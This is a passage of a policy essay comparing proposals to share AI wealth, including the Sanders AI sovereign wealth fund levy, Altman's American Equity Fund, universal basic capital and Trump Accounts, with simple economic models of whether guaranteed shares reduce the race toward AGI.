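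The levy would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, although it is usually called a one-time tax. The Treasury would receive one share for each new share that goes to an investor or employee, including shares that employees receive through options granted before the levy. Suppose an engineer holds shares that will be worth $100 million if her company succeeds. The levy would reduce their value to $50 million, whereas the Windfall Clause, at its illustrative rates, might leave her with $90 million. The bill would take much more from the winners of the personal race than the clause would, but the prospect of $50 million would still give people a good reason to join the race.

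A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the House speaker, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and for five years after leaving they could not work for one.

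Every year the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value, less its running costs. Congress would have to approve the money, and each Congress could choose how to divide it between direct payments, as in Alaska, and public services such as health care, education and housing, as in Norway. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that the first payment would be just over $1,000 per person if all the money went to cheques.

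According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A British fund in exchange for public help

Britain cannot easily demand half the shares of companies based in the United States. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, proposes that Britain bargain for a share instead. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would receive part of the gains when private companies create value with the help of public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets. It would extend Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million to invest in domestic start-ups.

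The most obvious of these scarce assets is a connection to the electricity grid. Byrne writes that another 315 data-centre projects have applied for one, though some applications are probably speculative or duplicates. Byrne adds that companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033. A company might give up a lot to have its data centre running five years sooner.

This is closer to the oil model than the American proposals are, because the state would be selling access to something it already controls. It also avoids most of the legal problems of taking shares. But unlike an oil well, a data centre can be built in another country that asks for less. Byrne wants Britain to adopt AI faster and sees the fund as a way to win public support for this, so he would probably not want to demand very much in return for access.

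### Turning shares into payments

One practical advantage of a levy in shares over a levy in cash is that the government can take half of a company without knowing what it's worth. Valuation becomes a difficulty later, when the Sanders fund has to calculate 5% of its own value. Shares that trade on an exchange have a price, but the Treasury would value private companies at least once a year, using the latest transaction, an appraisal or some other reasonable method.

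The price of a company's latest share sale can be a misleading guide to its value. A few investors might buy a small part of a company at a price that values it at $852 billion, even if nobody would pay $426 billion for half of it. The price may also have included special rights that ordinary shareholders lack. A generous valuation would entitle the public to a larger payment without bringing any cash into the fund.

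The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. If all of this came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount. Fast-growing technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and the commission, with half the votes, could not change this without the support of other shareholders.

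The commission might sell some shares anyway. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, it would own half as much of each company after about 14 years. The fund could still grow in value if share prices rose fast enough, but the public would gradually lose its votes and its claim on later growth. The government could also borrow to make the payments, betting public money that the fund's AI shares would grow faster than the debt.

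Share prices may not rise at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It warns that earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in crashes. Sanders's office answers that if AI shares fell, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would lose no purchase money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But if the fund lost half its value, the annual payments would soon halve too, reducing the income of people who relied on them.

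This risk is less serious for someone who mainly fears ending up in the permanent underclass. AI shares should be most valuable if AI takes over most work, which is when she would most need the income. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but she probably still has a job. The protection fails if an AI crash causes a recession, because she might then lose both her wages and her payment. It also fails if competition makes AI so cheap that most of the gains go to its customers rather than its makers. OpenAI's broader fund would do better in that case, because it would own shares in some of those customers.

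### Legal challenges and mixed businesses

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders levy under the Constitution. They could argue that the government was seizing property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. They could also argue that the levy was a direct tax on property, which Congress must divide among the states in proportion to their populations. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity and places it in the tax code, where Congress has wide powers. A court might accept this description, but a tax that leaves the government owning half of the company it taxes would be very unusual. Altman's 2.5% tax would take far less each year but could face the same direct-tax argument.

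A voluntary gift avoids these constitutional questions but raises others. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that it was unclear what legal authority an AI company had to transfer shares to the government. Directors would also have to justify to the other shareholders a gift worth $42.6 billion, which is harder than defending a Windfall Clause that would probably never cost anything. OpenAI's directors have more freedom than most because its business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public good against profit.

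They could also defend the gift as a way to win goodwill. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. That motive would make the stake easier to explain to investors but less attractive to the public, because a government that profits from AI companies may be reluctant to regulate them.

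Another difficulty is that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft run large AI businesses alongside others. The Sanders bill would give each of them 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. The new AI company could do no other business, share no directors or officers with a non-AI company, and enter no joint venture with one. The levy would then apply only to the AI company. The purpose is reasonable, because the public would get half of Google's AI business without also taking half of its advertising business.

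But AI is part of how these companies run their other products. Google runs its search engine on the same data centres and models that it rents to customers. The bill has no rule for dividing shared computers, staff or data, so whoever divided them would decide how much the public received. A parent company would want to keep its most valuable assets where the levy didn't apply. The bill also forbids any company with another line of business from owning an AI company. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Ninety days is a very short time to make these changes, and a rushed separation could do a lot of damage.

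### Effects on investment

The American Action Forum argues that government ownership would slow innovation, and analysts quoted by The Center Square expect that AI companies would move abroad. Under Sanders's bill, a company that reincorporated overseas would still owe the levy if its former shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers and a significant part of its business remained in the United States. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%. These rules might stop existing companies from avoiding the levy by reincorporating overseas, but they would do little to stop founders from starting new companies in London or Singapore.

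A truly one-time levy would take wealth that investors had already created, and it need not discourage future investment if they trusted the government not to repeat it. But the Sanders levy would affect future investment directly. A company might be worth $100 billion after the levy, with the government owning half. If it then raised $10 billion from new investors to build data centres, it would be worth $110 billion. The government would still own half, so its stake would grow by $5 billion although it had contributed nothing. The new investors would insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, so the existing private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion.

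They would agree to this only if they expected the data centres to earn far more than they cost. Otherwise the company would borrow the money or not build them. A start-up approaching $200 million in AI revenue might delay growing or sell itself to a larger rival, because its owners would lose half the company once it crossed that line.

Slower investment is a smaller objection for people who think AI is advancing too fast. Sanders himself wants Americans to be able to slow it down. If AGI came later, people would have more time to prepare for it, and the personal race might become less frantic, though it might also just last longer. If only the United States slowed down, AI companies in other countries could catch up, and their profits would not belong to the American public.

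### Who would control the votes

Sanders wants the public's shares to carry substantial voting power. His bill would require companies to issue matching shares of every class, so even founders whose shares carry extra votes would lose half of their voting power. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. The commission would not have a majority, but it could block any proposal that needed one.

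It would also have to place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally risk a lawsuit if they disregard shareholders' interests, but these representatives could pursue the five goals even at the company's expense without being held liable.

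American Action Forum fears that politicians would use these seats for their own purposes. A supplier might win a contract because of its friends in the White House, and other directors might vote with the government for fear of retaliation. The bill offers some protection by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and letting the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

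These protections are weaker than they look. The majority party's leaders in each chamber would write every list of candidates, and the bill requires them only to consult members of the other party on some seats. A party that held Congress and the White House could fill four seats with its own members and pick agreeable people from outside the party for the rest. The Supreme Court might also strike down the limit on removal, as it has narrowed such limits in several cases since 2020. Norway's fund would be much less useful to a politician who wanted to control companies, because it owns only a small share of each.

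American Action Forum also objects that the government would have representatives on the boards of competing companies. American law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's representatives have the same goals.

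Some coordination might be good for AI safety. In the model by Bova and colleagues, firms take fewer risks when the losers share in the winner's prize. An owner with half of every leading lab would have little reason to care which one reached AGI first and a strong reason to avoid a disaster. It could press all of them to slow down together. The ban on coordination might forbid this, depending on whether a court regarded a joint safety measure as competitive conduct.

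### Taxes and public AI instead of shares

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should have more influence over AI and more of its wealth, but they think owning shares is a poor way to get either. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with a stake in AI companies would start to serve those companies' interests. They propose raising the money through taxes and gaining the influence through AI systems that public institutions build and run.

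Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing data centres on the energy they use. Another option is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Either tax would raise money from the first year, which could go to services or directly to citizens. The government would not have to value a company, split it up or vote its shares. But an energy tax raises less as chips become more efficient. Neither tax gives the public any of the gains when share prices rise, so people who received only a tax-funded payment would miss any surge in AI shares just before AGI, unless the government raised the tax enough to make up the difference.

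The "AI Public Option" would be a publicly run model that anyone could use. Private companies would have to match or improve on it to win customers. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss researchers and public servants built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed training data. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

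If a public model did catch up, it could weaken the personal race in a way that a wealth fund cannot. Private labs would have to charge less, so their shares would be worth less and people would gain less from owning them before AGI. Catching up would be extremely expensive, though. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

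### What the planned share listings would change

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares on a stock exchange. Listing would make a wealth fund easier to run, because the shares would have a daily price and the fund could sell some when it needed cash. It would also let more people own shares in AI companies without any new law. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans are likely to profit from Anthropic long before any proposal for a national fund is enacted. Those gains will help teachers and other public employees whose plans invested, and the taxpayers who support the plans, but most Americans will have no claim on them.

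Listing could also make a later levy less fair. Founders and early employees will be able to sell their shares, often to pension plans and index funds, and put the money into land or other companies. If Congress then took half of every AI company, the new owners would bear much of the loss, while people who had joined the race early and sold in time would keep their gains.

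## Universal basic capital and citizen equity funds

With a state fund, politicians decide each year how much citizens receive. Universal basic capital would give citizens the shares directly, and a citizen equity fund is one way to do this.

People use these terms loosely. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, describe the basic model as a wealth fund in which citizens have individual accounts, but their examples include Norway's oil fund, which has no such accounts. The policies are easier to tell apart by who controls the asset. A woman who receives a basic income of $500 a month controls the money once it arrives but owns nothing that produces it. If the state holds shares on her behalf, it decides how to vote them and when to sell. If she holds the shares in her own name, she makes those decisions, subject to any legal restrictions, and the company pays any dividends directly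 to her.

### From philanthropy to shut-off switches

Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked the same question in June 2026. They listed the main proposals in increasing order of how much control each would give people over the capital that may produce most income after AGI.

| Proposal | What people receive | How they can influence AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They can't |
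| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | By electing politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| AI wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state holds | Through a government that also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | By voting the shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with shut-off switches | Equipment of their own, with a device that controls it | By redirecting, stopping or even destroying the equipment |

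The differences matter most when a company moves abroad. A government can tax only firms that do business in its territory, so a basic income could lose part of its funding if those firms left. A shareholder is entitled to dividends wherever the company goes, and a citizen who owns her shares does not depend on her government to pass them on.

The switches are meant to replace strikes. Workers can now withdraw their labour if a government or employer treats them badly, but this will no longer be a threat once robots do the work. A switch would let people shut off the machines instead. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that it would be very dangerous if done badly, since one angry owner might shut down something that everyone depends on. Bostrom describes a safer version for countries that invest in American AI companies. Data centres would run only while enough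 of these countries kept sending coded messages, so only a large majority of them could stop the data centres.

Ordinary shares may give people less control than their ranking suggests. One shareholder among 250 million has practically no influence. If she owns her shares through an index fund, the fund's manager usually votes them on her behalf. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Individual ownership may secure people's income more than it gives them a say in what AI firms do.

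Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of paying people cash and letting them buy shares if they wanted any. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state to look after them. Their choices also affect others, since a few very rich owners could use their machines to gain undue political power if nobody else owned any. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects a gun owner's neighbours too. The state might also be able to acquire or manage capital more cheaply than millions of individuals could, for example because only large investors can buy into private companies.

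The point about cost supports a state fund at least as much as individual ownership, because a fund can buy private shares and manage them for everybody. The other two reasons for giving people shares hold only if people keep them, and somebody who would have spent the cash can also sell her shares and spend the proceeds.

### Berggruen and Gardels's case for ownership

Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels, who founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more unequal when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. A basic income moves some money from owners to everyone else, but the owners keep their assets, so the wealth gap continues to widen. Berggruen and Gardels want everyone to earn the return on capital, and call this "pre-distribution" because people would own assets before the gains arrived. They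 also think a basic income would divide society into givers and takers, while shared ownership would give everyone a reason to want the economy to succeed.

Suppose a woman receives $100,000 in shares that return 7% a year while the economy grows by 3%. If she reinvests everything, she will have about $761,000 after 30 years, while the economy will have grown to 2.4 times its size. But if she has lost her job to AI, she has to live on her shares. If she spends $4,000 of the first year's $7,000 and the same proportion afterwards, her holding grows by 3% a year, the same rate as the economy. The wealth of a billionaire who spends almost none of his return still grows faster than hers. The argument from compound growth works best for people who have wages to live on and can reinvest their returns.

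Many of the successful funds that Berggruen and Gardels describe also depend on wages. Australian employers have had to pay into retirement accounts for their workers since the early 1990s, and the accounts now hold about $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Such accounts cannot help someone who never finds a job. Tax breaks for savers would do little for her either, because many people have almost nothing saved. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey that found half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, and they conclude that governments would have to provide the first deposit.

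One source of money could be a "data dividend" from companies that profit from the public's data. After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the idea in 2019, the Berggruen Institute hired consultants to work out a possible tax. The consultants considered a 1% tax on what large companies earned in California from online platforms, targeted advertising and selling personal data. At 2021 levels it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 for each adult in the state. Berggruen and Gardels expect the tax would raise much more now that generative AI has increased the value of Californian companies, but recognise that companies might leave the state to avoid it.

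Another idea is for the government to give each child an interest-free loan of $1,000 to invest, due after 18 years. At a 7% return, the investment would grow to about $3,400, so the child would keep about $2,400 after repaying the loan. The government could then lend the $1,000 again, though it would have earned no interest and inflation would have reduced the money's value.

A levy on companies could raise larger sums. Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, suggests taking 1% of the market value of the largest technology companies each year, possibly in shares. Later, all businesses worth more than about $5 billion might give up 0.5% of their equity a year for ten years, or 5% in total. The state would only collect the shares and pass them to personal accounts, so Gardels considers the plan individualist rather than socialist. This also answers the fear that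 politicians would run the companies. Existing shareholders would still lose part of their wealth, so "pre-distribution" is also a form of redistribution.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman proposed a citizen equity fund for the United States in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), several years before the current plans. He argued that AI would shift power from labour to capital, so the government should tax companies and land, which would make up most of the world's value.

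According to the blog semiautomaticwaffle (2025), large companies would pay an annual 2.5% tax in shares, and private landowners would pay about 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and the cash. Altman thought that within a decade it could pay every adult $13,500 a year. For 250 million adults, that would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, so the taxed companies and land would have to be worth about $135 trillion.

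The two taxes complement each other. The land tax would give people cash to live on even if companies paid no dividends, and landowners cannot avoid it by moving their land abroad. The shares would let people benefit if AI made companies much more valuable.

If a state fund kept the shares raised by the company tax, the public would own half of every large company after about 27 years. Under Altman's fund, the public would own that much only if people kept their shares. If everyone sold their shares as soon as they received them, investors would own the companies much as before, and the fund would amount to a basic income.

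Altman has since suggested other ways to share AI's gains. In 2024 he described "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to part of a very powerful AI system to use, sell or donate. Most people would probably sell their share because they would have little use for that much computing power, so in practice they would receive a cash payment that varied with its price. Gardels reports that Altman later said he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, writes that in May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and favoured either basic compute or public wealth funds.

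Gardels presents this as a move from income to ownership, but the fund Altman proposed in 2021 would already have paid people partly in shares. The plans have also become vaguer since then. Altman's essay named two taxes and their rates, while OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 did not specify how a public fund would be financed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is no more definite, listing equity-sharing, basic income and wealth funds as possible responses to extreme unemployment and saying the company is less certain about the right answers in that case.

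### Trump Accounts and California's study

The United States already gives some of its citizens capital. Under a July 2025 law, the Treasury deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Trump shares new details on 'Trump Accounts' savings program* explains that any American under 18 with a Social Security number may have an account, but children born before 2025 do not get the deposit. Berggruen and Gardels mistakenly write that every child under eight would receive it. At 18, the owners can withdraw the money for education, a home or a business.

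Since July 4, 2026, relatives, employers and others have been able to contribute up to a combined $5,000 a year to each child's Trump Account. The money must go into funds that track the whole American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Charities and governments may exceed the limit if they give to a whole group, such as all children in a state.

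The deposit goes to every eligible child, but the right to add $5,000 a year is worth much more to a rich family than to a poor one. At a 7% return, a child who receives only the deposit will have about $3,400 at 18, while one whose family contributes the maximum every year will have about $173,000. Critics quoted in *Trump wants $1,000 investment accounts to help newborn Americans* (Balingit, 2025) say that poor families have more immediate needs. The accounts also do nothing directly for adults now competing for position, and the first children to receive the deposit cannot withdraw it until 2043.

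These children already own some AI shares. Companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, so over $400 of a $1,000 deposit in a fund that tracks the index is invested in them. OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration raised the possibility of adding shares in OpenAI. Officials separately considered letting billionaires donate company shares directly to the accounts. The accounts accepted only cash at the time, according to Miami Herald's *Trump Accounts may soon welcome a controversial new asset* (2026). Brad Gerstner, the investor who led the campaign for the accounts, had written that gifts "may be cash / shares", but he later called reports of the plan misleading.

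Donated shares could make the accounts very unequal. Roll (2026) describes the worry that one child might receive shares in the next Nvidia and another in a future Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. If the donated shares were in a single AI company, a child could gain far more from AGI than from an index fund, or lose everything if a competitor built AGI first. Spreading each gift across all the accounts would treat children equally, but every account would still depend on that one company.

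California has said it will consider universal basic capital for adults too, but has committed to very little. On May 21, 2026, Newsom signed an order on AI and work. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore. The order itself, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), does not contain the term. In it, Newsom asks officials to support employee-owned companies and to review, by mid-November, whether workers who lose their jobs should receive shares or other compensation. California does not appear to have published a study of universal basic capital by early December.

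Neither measure would give shares to everyone. Severance shares would go only to people who had a job to lose, and employee ownership would leave out anyone who worked for the government or was unemployed. Employee ownership would also tie a worker's savings to her employer, so if an AI company drove that employer out of business, she would lose both her wages and her shares. A universal scheme would need another source of money, and Newsom seems unlikely to choose an annual tax on large fortunes. *Gavin Newsom backs measure to kill the billionaire tax* (Kuang, 2026) reported in October that Newsom supported a ballot measure to ban future wealth taxes.

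### Shares for everyone or shares that anyone can buy

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would spread ownership of AGI companies by selling shares to people around the world rather than giving them away. Governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. Bostrom isn't strongly convinced of the proposal, but thinks it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

One of these alternatives is a national AGI project owned by the United States. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population.

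The same arithmetic applies to any citizen equity fund that covers only Americans. Its shares would be more unequally distributed across the world than shares in general are now. A fund for everyone on Earth would have a coefficient of 0, but Bostrom doubts that those who now hold power would agree to a much more inclusive arrangement. Even so, a poor American would be better off with a free share from a national fund than with the right to buy one.

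If AI shares rose a hundredfold by the time AGI arrived, an investor who had put in $1 million would have $100 million, while someone who had put in her entire savings of $500 would have $50,000. The gap between them would have grown from about $1 million to almost $100 million. If she received a free share instead, she could keep her $500 for emergencies.

Bostrom gives a reason why open investment might calm the race. People may not be reassured that somebody will probably be generous after AGI, even if this is true. A stake whose value they can watch rise might comfort them more and discourage "desperate moves" to increase their portion. This is plausible for a government or a wealthy family that can buy a large stake, but a rising share price would remind someone without savings of what she is missing.

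There is already some evidence that letting anyone invest is not enough. Bostrom describes his model as close to current arrangements, since anyone with an investment account can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the leading chip designer. But the fear of a permanent underclass still spread in Silicon Valley, among people who had better access to these shares than almost anyone.

### A cash offer on the first day

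Another problem is that people may sell their shares. Suppose the government gives every adult $5,000 in AI shares, and on the first day a dealer offers $4,000 in cash to a cleaner who is two months behind on her rent. The shares might be worth $500,000 after AGI, but selling could still be sensible, because she could lose her home next week and may doubt that she would ever receive the larger sum.

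If the law lets her sell freely, the price she gets will depend on whether she can find other buyers. Shares that trade on an exchange have a public price, so she could ignore the dealer and sell for about $5,000. Shares in a private company are harder to value, and dealers could make large profits by buying from people who need money quickly. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to dealers and insiders who built up large holdings.

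If people could sell their shares freely, shares would move from those who need cash to those who have it, even at a fair price. If a fifth of 250 million adults sold in the first year, buyers would acquire shares worth $250 billion. Anyone who expected AGI to multiply the shares' value would have a reason to buy as many as possible beforehand, which would add to the personal race the shares were supposed to calm.

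Yearly distributions, as in Altman's plan, would protect people from losing everything in one bad decision. If the cleaner sold this year's shares, she would still receive more next year. She would keep her floor, but the buyers would own more of the companies every year, so the gap between her and them would keep growing.

The law could make the cleaner wait before selling. Gardels describes a plan, from a discussion with technology leaders, under which large listed companies would contribute 2% of their value in shares each year. Every adult who voted in elections would receive an account that tracked the whole stock market, but could not touch it for at least 20 years. If AGI arrived during those 20 years, the plan would protect the cleaner because she would see what her investment had become worth before she could sell it, though it would not help her pay rent in the meantime. If the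 waiting period ended before AGI arrived, buyers could make their offers then.

A dealer could still pay the cleaner now in return for a promise to hand over her shares when the period ended. Courts could refuse to enforce such promises. Dealers would then offer less because of the risk, which would discourage the trade, but people desperate enough to accept would get even less for their shares.

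A temporary ban on selling shares can become indefinite, as one did in Alaska. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new corporations. They could not sell the shares for 20 years, and many people feared that outsiders would take over the corporations and their land once the ban ended. Before it did, Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

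A fully inalienable share would go further, because the cleaner could never sell it. Nobody could build a fortune by buying citizens' shares, however soon they expected AGI. A dealer might still offer to buy her future dividends, but Congress could forbid this too. Trammell and Ho point out that US law already bars Americans from borrowing against their Social Security payments. Congress would also have to stop people from selling their shareholder votes, or a buyer could gain control of a company without owning the shares.

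When a citizen died, her share could return to the fund, which could give it to a newborn child. If parents could leave their shares to their children instead, some people would inherit several and others might inherit none, so ownership would slowly become concentrated again even if nobody sold their shares.

However, an inalienable share is useful to her only if it pays something. If the companies reinvested all their profits, she might own an asset worth $500,000 that she could neither sell nor live on. The companies would have to pay regular dividends, or the government would have to add a cash payment. With regular dividends, her share would resemble a basic income that rose and fell with AI profits, except that she would also have a vote and a legal claim on the companies.

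Whether a permanent ban on selling the shares is fair depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop her from making a mistake, a short delay and an honest estimate of the shares' value might be enough, since she knows better than Congress how badly she needs money for rent. A permanent ban makes more sense if the aim is to stop a few people from owning all the machines, because even a sensible sale adds to that concentration. But she would then bear the burden of protecting everyone else, so it would be fairer to combine the ban with enough cash to get her through an emergency.

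An inalienable share would end the race to buy up citizens' shares, apart from illegal deals, but it would not affect the shares that investors already own. If citizens held a tenth of every AI company, people could still compete for the other nine-tenths.

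## Does a guaranteed share lower the gain from racing?

If citizens owned a tenth of AI, how hard people competed for the rest would depend on how much better off they expected the winners to be and how much they cared about the difference.

A guaranteed share often both raises the minimum people receive and narrows the gap between winners and losers, but these effects are separate. A government that taxed the winners and spent the money on warships would narrow the gap without raising the minimum.

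### Four attitudes to the same prize

The following numbers are only an illustration. A woman can join the race by taking a job at an AI company she distrusts. She ends up with 1,000 units of wealth if she wins and 1 if she loses. Joining raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling someone's wealth makes her better off by the same amount however rich she already is. Under this assumption, the difference in utility between having 1,000 units of wealth and having 1 is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Five per cent of that is about 0.35, so she would value joining the race as much as having 41% more wealth whether she won or lost.

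A floor of 100 would leave her with 100 units if she lost. The gain from racing would fall to 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, which is worth as much to her as 12% more wealth. If the scheme also halved what winners keep, the gain would fall to 0.05 × ln 5, or about 0.08.

Other people value money differently. Someone who fears destitution might want only the 50 units they need to live on. Someone with linear utility values the thousandth unit as much as the first. Someone else might care only about ranking above those who lost. The table gives the gain from racing for each of them, counting the 50 units or the higher rank as worth 1. Because the columns use different units, only numbers in the same column are comparable.

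| Loser has | Winner has | Wants only 50 units | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility | Cares only about rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.12 | 45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.35 | 4,995 | 0.05 |

The guaranteed share removes the whole reason to race for someone driven by fear, and about two-thirds of the reason for someone with logarithmic utility. It makes little difference to someone with linear utility, who responds much more when winners keep less. Neither change affects someone who wants rank, because the winner still comes first.

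The last row multiplies both of the original outcomes by 100. The loser is as rich as she would be with the floor, but with logarithmic utility the gain from racing is back at 0.35. So people who say that even the losers will be rich after AGI may be right, but that doesn't give someone like her a reason to stop racing.

An equal payment narrows the absolute gap between winning and losing only if the winners fund it. If everyone, winners included, received an extra 100 units from an outside source, the woman with logarithmic utility would gain about 0.12 from racing, much as before. With linear utility she would still gain 50, because the difference between winning and losing would still be 999 units.

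Racing also has drawbacks, such as long hours and unease about what the company is building. If these reduce the utility of the woman with logarithmic utility by 0.2, she takes the job when there is no floor and turns it down when there is one. If they reduce it by only 0.05, she takes the job either way. The share changes the decision only for people whose drawbacks outweigh the gain from racing with a floor but not the gain without one.

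A floor could even draw some people into the race, because it makes gambling safer. Suppose the same woman has 30 units in a broad index fund. She could instead put everything into one AI company, with a 10% chance of ending up with 1,000 units and a 90% chance of ending up with 1. On the logarithmic scale, the fund is worth 3.4 and the gamble only 0.7, so she keeps the fund. Now suppose the government promises to top up anyone who has less than 100 units to 100. The fund is then worth 4.6 and the gamble 4.8, so she gambles, because she will have at least 100 units either way. If everybody instead received 100 units on top of what they already had, she would narrowly prefer to keep the fund. This is an argument for giving everyone the same share rather than guaranteeing a minimum.

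### Ten rivals and one prize

So far the woman's chances have depended only on her own decision. In a real race they also depend on how hard her rivals try, so a guaranteed share that makes them relax affects what she should do.

Economists often study racing with a Tullock contest, in which people spend effort to win a prize and each person's chance of winning equals their fraction of the total effort. It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that each of *n* equal rivals for a prize *V* will spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 9.

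The ten contestants each spend 9 to compete for a prize of 100. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 10, so each expects a net gain of only 1. They would all do better if each spent 1. But if the others spent 1, any one of them could spend 21, raise her chance of winning to 70%, and expect a net gain of 49.

If the rivals instead share half the prize equally, regardless of effort, and compete for the other half, each spends 4.5. Each receives 5 for certain and expects another 5 from the contest, for a net gain of 5.5 instead of 1. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* finds that an organiser who wants people to try as hard as possible should normally do the opposite and give the winner everything.

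The calculation assumes that the rivals are identical, have linear utility and choose their effort at the same time. It also assumes that each unit of effort costs as much as the last and that the shared half comes out of the prize. If a government gave each rival 5 from a source other than the prize, each would still spend 9.

Effort in this contest rises in proportion to the prize, and the prize for AGI could be very large. If the prize were 100,000, each of the ten rivals would want to spend 9,000, or 4,500 if they shared half of it. But people have limited time and savings. If nobody could spend more than 20, all ten would spend 20 whether or not they shared half the prize, and sharing would not reduce their spending until it covered about 99.8% of the prize. A modest share may therefore not reduce the effort of people who already put everything they have into the race.

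People can also decide not to compete. Corchón calculates how many will enter if they could do ordinary work instead. When ordinary work yields 1 unit, ten people compete for a prize of 100. If society shares half the prize with everyone, including those who stay out, only seven compete for the remaining 50. Each of the seven spends about 6, which is more than each would spend if ten people competed for the same 50, but total spending is slightly lower than it would be with ten.

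AI may counteract the effect of sharing by making ordinary work less rewarding, which draws more people into the race. If work yielded only a quarter of a unit, twenty people would compete for the full prize and fourteen for half of it. So sharing could cut total effort roughly in half and still leave more people in the race than before AI reduced the value of their work.

Sharing can have a much larger effect when racing endangers the racers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI labs that compete for commercial leadership while any one of them might cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario, not from data. In the model's starting case, the labs put half their computing power into research, and progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes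 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early improved a lab's chance of winning only half as much, research would fall to 8% of computing power, the same progress would take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would drop to 49%.

In Gan's model, a lab's incentive to race depends on how much arriving early improves its chances, multiplied by the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to own. If the labs agreed to split half the prize equally, this fraction would halve, and so would their speed. But if the public took half of each lab's total value, as under the Sanders levy, the fraction would stay the same, and the labs would race as fast as before unless the government used its votes to slow them down.

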